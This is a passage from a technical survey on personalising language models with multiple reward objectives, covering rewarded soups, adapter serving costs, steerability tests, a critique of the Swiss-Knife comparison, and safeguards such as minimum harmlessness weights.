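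Whether this coverage is enough depends on how well the policy generalises. The reward for a combination is the average of the separate rewards, so the optimal policy's log-probability is the sum of one term per preference, the reference policy's log-probability and a constant for each prompt. A policy that learned these terms separately could handle combinations it had never seen. Soups rely on the same additive structure. Jang and colleagues trained Prompted-MORL on every combination, so they did not test whether it generalises to unseen ones. A better test would leave some combinations out of training and compare Prompted-MORL and soups on them.

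Extending to 16 combinations may even have taken more compute with soups. If every run made one pass through the 10,000 prompts, training the two new experts took 20,000 prompts in total and retraining Prompted-MORL took 10,000, although the Prompted-MORL run scored each response three times. The clearer advantage of soups is that the old experts stay unchanged, so users who don't want the new styles get the same model as before. Retraining a conditional policy can change its answers for everyone, so the developer has to test it again.

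Methods that discover groups can take much more compute. When Ferrara and colleagues tested BA-DPO, EM-DPO took five times as many training steps as any other method because it trained three policies over four rounds, so they ran it only on the 0.5-billion-parameter model. MaxMin-RLHF also repeats its EM rounds, but it refits reward models in those rounds and trains the policy only after the groups are settled. BA-DPO takes much less compute because it keeps a single policy and adds at most a few numbers per annotator, but it can only represent differences along the attributes that the developer names.

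### Serving users with different weights

Experts take little extra storage if they are adapters. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) contrasts storing a full model for every task with storing one base model and many small adapters. At two bytes per parameter, ten full copies of a 7-billion-parameter model take 140 gigabytes, while one copy with ten adapters of 20 million parameters each takes 14.4 gigabytes.

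Running the adapters efficiently is harder. A server handles many requests as a batch, and one pass through the weights produces the next token for every user in the batch, so those users must share the same weights. *EpiLoRA* (2026) explains that merging an adapter into the base model produces a separate model for each adapter, so requests for different adapters can no longer share a batch. If 100 users have different mixing weights, the server needs 100 merged models, or 1.4 terabytes of weights at this size, and must run each one separately. Merging makes more sense when many users share a few mixtures, such as the eight combinations in the first personalized soups experiment.

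The alternative is to leave the adapters unmerged. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes how recent systems do this. They compute the base model's part for the whole batch together, then add the update from each request's own adapter. A soup of $N$ experts would turn a layer's input $h$ into

$$Wh + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i B_i A_i h$$

where $W$ is the base weight matrix and $B_i A_i$ is expert $i$'s update. This gives the same output as merging the updates first. Every user needs the same $N$ adapters, and only the mixing weights $\lambda_i$ differ, so a system that accepts separate mixing weights for each request could process the whole batch together. Panacea's users could share a batch in the same way, since their preference weights only change the strengths of shared components.

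Unmerged adapters slow the model down. *EpiLoRA* measured this slowdown for one adapter on Qwen3-8B, serving a single request with the default settings of vLLM, a widely used serving program. The adapter added 16% to the response time when the base weights used 16 bits each, 26% with 8 bits and 43% with 4 bits. Compressing the base model speeds up its part of the work, so the adapter takes a larger share of the total time. A soup has to run several adapters, though combining them into one larger adapter could avoid repeating some of the overhead.

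The slowdown is greater when users need many different adapters, as they would if each small group had its own. *LoRazor* (2026) increased the number of different adapters in a batch of 256 requests from 8 to 128, and the time per token for Mistral-7B rose from 36 to 80 milliseconds. Part of this slowdown was avoidable, because the software reserved enough capacity for each adapter to process the whole batch. Reserving only what each adapter needed cut the time spent on adapters by about 29%. *Scute* (2026) reports serving between 64 and 1,024 customers' adapters on one workstation GPU, although the customers were synthetic.

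Putting the group or preference in the prompt avoids these problems because everyone uses the same weights. However, it makes the input longer. A group label adds a negligible amount, but a method like FSPO, which includes several past comparisons, can add substantially more.

Production services already run separate adapters, at least for images. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) examines which adapters their users request together. But users who combine image adapters probably want a particular subject or style, not a compromise between conflicting preferences.

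### Four tests of steerability

A policy is steerable if changing a setting changes its behaviour as requested. Four tests make this more precise:

1. **Direction.** Giving a reward more weight does not lower its score.
2. **Amount.** A user with preference weights $\mu$ gets the policy that is best for those weights.
3. **Range.** The settings reach both extremes and the compromises between them, without large gaps.
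4. **Side effects.** Behaviour unrelated to the setting stays the same.

A policy that is optimal for every requested weighting always passes the direction test. Suppose a user gives $R_1$ more weight, keeping the other weights in proportion, and the score on $R_1$ falls. To be optimal, the new policy must do better on the other rewards taken together. But then it would also have beaten the old policy under the old weights, where those rewards counted for more. A fall larger than measurement error therefore means that at least one of the two policies was not optimal.

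A soup can pass the direction and range tests but fail the amount test. The earlier one-weight example, with $R_1 = -x^2$ and $R_2 = -4(x-1)^2$, shows this. A soup that gives the second expert a share $\lambda$ is at $x = \lambda$. For a user who gives $R_2$ a weight of $\mu$, the weighted reward is $-(1-\mu)\lambda^2 - 4\mu(1-\lambda)^2$. It is highest at

$$\lambda = \frac{4\mu}{1+3\mu}$$

| User's weight on $R_2$ | Best share of the second expert | Reward lost by setting $\lambda = \mu$ |
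|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.144 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.225 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.068 |

If the developer sets $\lambda = \mu$, a user who asks for an equal balance gets the soup that suits someone who gives $R_2$ a weight of only 0.2.

The best share also depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing $R_2$ by 4 would make 0.5 the best share for equal weights, but "equal weights" would then describe a different preference. Users never see these scales, so a developer should show users examples of the results rather than ask them for numbers.

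How much this matters varies by task. On image captioning, Rame and colleagues found that both setting $\lambda = \mu$ and choosing $\lambda$ on separate data were close to optimal. Kong and colleagues found much larger losses on summaries. *RecSoup* (Jia, Xie and Zhang, 2026) trains a small network to convert preference weights into mixing weights and requires each score to rise with its weight. It addresses recommender systems, where updates for accuracy and for diversity had little common structure, so simple interpolation was a poor fit. The same approach could calibrate soups of language models.

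If a policy is conditioned on a group label, a developer can swap the labels to test whether its outputs change in the intended direction, but there may be no setting between two groups. A policy that takes requests in words lets users ask for intermediate changes, but "slightly shorter" may not have half the effect of "much shorter". A group-blind max-min policy gives users no setting, and the developer can change its balance between groups only by retraining it.

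### A comparison of soups with a rival method

*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) compares rewarded soups with its own method, which leaves the main model's weights unchanged. A smaller model proposes seven continuations at each step, and three adapters score them for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The method weights these scores by the user's preferences, compares the continuations in pairs, and samples one, favouring those that did best.

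The researchers tested seven settings: each objective alone, each pair in equal shares, and all three equally. At every setting, a language model judged answers to 120 prompts for quality, safety and honesty. Five of the seven soups were on the Pareto front, compared with four of the seven Swiss-Knife settings. But the soups' results were much less evenly spread, with a spacing score of 0.0865, compared with 0.0024 for Swiss-Knife (lower is more even).

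Neither measure is much evidence of how well a method can be steered. A setting is on the front here if no other setting of the same method beats it on all three scores. The unmodified model ignores the weights, yet four of its settings are on its front because its scores vary slightly from run to run. If seven settings had random, independent scores, an average of 4.1 would be on the front, so five is not much better than chance.

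The spacing score measures how much the distance from each setting to its nearest neighbour varies. When it is recalculated from the published averages, one soup, the harmlessness expert on its own, accounts for nearly all of the soups' unevenness. Without it, their score falls to about 0.009. A method that produced identical results at every setting would score zero, the best possible score. Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that Swiss-Knife's tight spacing partly reflects how little its results vary.

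The next table gives more direct evidence. The range is the difference between a method's highest and lowest average scores across the seven settings. The correlation compares the order of the requested weights with the order of the resulting scores, with helpfulness matched to quality. The figures for soups and the unmodified model were recalculated from the published averages.

| Score | Range, unmodified model | Range, soups | Range, Swiss-Knife | Correlation, soups | Correlation, Swiss-Knife |
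|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.049 | 0.308 | 0.034 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Safety | 0.013 | 0.088 | 0.018 | 0.95 | −0.09 |
| Honesty | 0.033 | 0.203 | 0.044 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Soups responded more strongly to the weights on quality and safety, while Swiss-Knife's scores moved little more than those of the model that ignored the weights. With just seven settings, only the correlation of 0.95 is clearly above zero. Swiss-Knife produced better answers overall, with a harmonic mean of 0.797 across its three average scores, compared with 0.708 for soups and 0.750 for the unmodified model. A user who wants a good general answer might prefer Swiss-Knife, even though changing its weights has little effect.

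The soups failed the direction test on honesty. With helpfulness and harmlessness weighted equally, raising the weight on honesty from zero to one third and then to one lowered the honesty score from 0.686 to 0.669 and then to 0.598. The score of 0.598 comes from the honesty expert alone and is below the unmodified model's average of 0.651, so merging is probably not the main cause. The expert's training apparently did not improve what the judge was measuring.

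Another weakness in the range test is that quality changed unevenly. Moving from helpfulness alone to an equal mix with harmlessness lowered quality from 0.714 to 0.675, but moving on to harmlessness alone lowered it to 0.408, so nearly 90% of the drop came in the second half of the range. The honesty score also fell to 0.483, an unwanted side effect for someone who only asked for safer answers.

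These results may understate how well soups can perform. The paper describes the merging only as linear, so it is unclear whether the researchers averaged the complete updates or mistakenly averaged the adapters' factors separately. They also tuned their own method but used published default settings for the soups.

The Swiss-Knife experiments also show that unequal reward scales can distort the balance a user requests. The harmlessness scores varied about six times as much between continuations as the honesty scores. Without correction, equal weights would give honesty only about 9% of the influence. Swiss-Knife therefore divides each adapter's scores by their spread among the seven continuations. Removing all the method's score adjustments lowered honesty from 0.660 to 0.414 but left safety almost unchanged.

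Changing a weight in Swiss-Knife adds no delay, and swapping an adapter takes 0.05 milliseconds. But Swiss-Knife generated only 2.13 tokens per second, compared with 24.5 for the unmodified model, so a 500-token answer would take almost four minutes instead of 20 seconds. MOD, which combines several models' predictions for every token, generated 8.08 tokens per second. A merged soup avoids this extra work, but each batch can only serve users who want the same mixture.

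### Who sets the weights

With an aggregated reward, the developer decides the trade-offs before training, often without stating them. Rame and colleagues argue that choosing the mixture after training makes these decisions more transparent. Choosing it then can also let users make the decisions themselves. Jang and colleagues want users to declare their own preferences and decide how much personal information to reveal.

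But users may not know which settings give them what they want. Shen and colleagues instead infer the weights from users' choices between pairs of outputs. After 500 choices between stories, their method gave one simulated user more weight on expressive writing and another more weight on clear, coherent storytelling. It also estimates how uncertain each weight is, so a developer could keep a user's weights close to a shared default until the evidence is strong. However, people may choose flattering answers even if they would not ask for flattery when setting the weights themselves, so they should be able to see and correct the inferred weights.

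Some decisions affect people other than the user. For example, an employer's preferred style for job references affects the applicants. Ferrara and colleagues recommend that the people affected help decide which attributes count as bias. The developer of a group-robust policy also makes a decision that affects others by choosing to put the worst-served group first.

### What should stay the same for everyone

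Tone, length and technical level are the easiest things to leave to users, because a poor choice mostly affects the person who made it. That is less true of factual accuracy and protection against serious harm. Rame and colleagues warn that personalisation could reinforce people's biases and narrow the information they see. They support "personalization within bounds" and suggest that expert models trained on carefully inspected rewards could set those bounds.

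Developers need to test the soups as well as the experts, because a soup can make errors that none of its experts makes, as the summaries about Malawi showed. A simple precaution is to set a minimum weight for harmlessness. In the Swiss-Knife comparison, soups with no weight on harmlessness had safety scores between 0.910 and 0.940, below the unmodified model's 0.975. With one third of the weight on harmlessness, the score was 0.974, and with half it was at least 0.993.

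A minimum weight on harmlessness does not guarantee safe behaviour on any particular prompt. If the minimum is half the total weight, equal weighting of harmlessness and helpfulness meets it. But if a dangerous answer scores 3 points lower than a refusal on harmlessness and 4 points higher on helpfulness, equal weighting favours the dangerous answer by half a point. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in helpfulness can outweigh any harm. A fixed rule that blocks the answer regardless of its other scores would prevent this. Karmakar and colleagues suggest such a rule, which would remove continuations above a harm threshold before their method chooses between them.

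Numerical settings are easier to limit than written requests. A developer can restrict a soup to a tested range of mixing weights, but can't test every way a user might phrase a request to a conditional policy. The developer can train the conditional policy to put safety ahead of the stated preference, and should test it with requests designed to reverse that order. For either kind of policy, asking the same factual and safety questions across the permitted settings would reveal changes that users were not meant to control.
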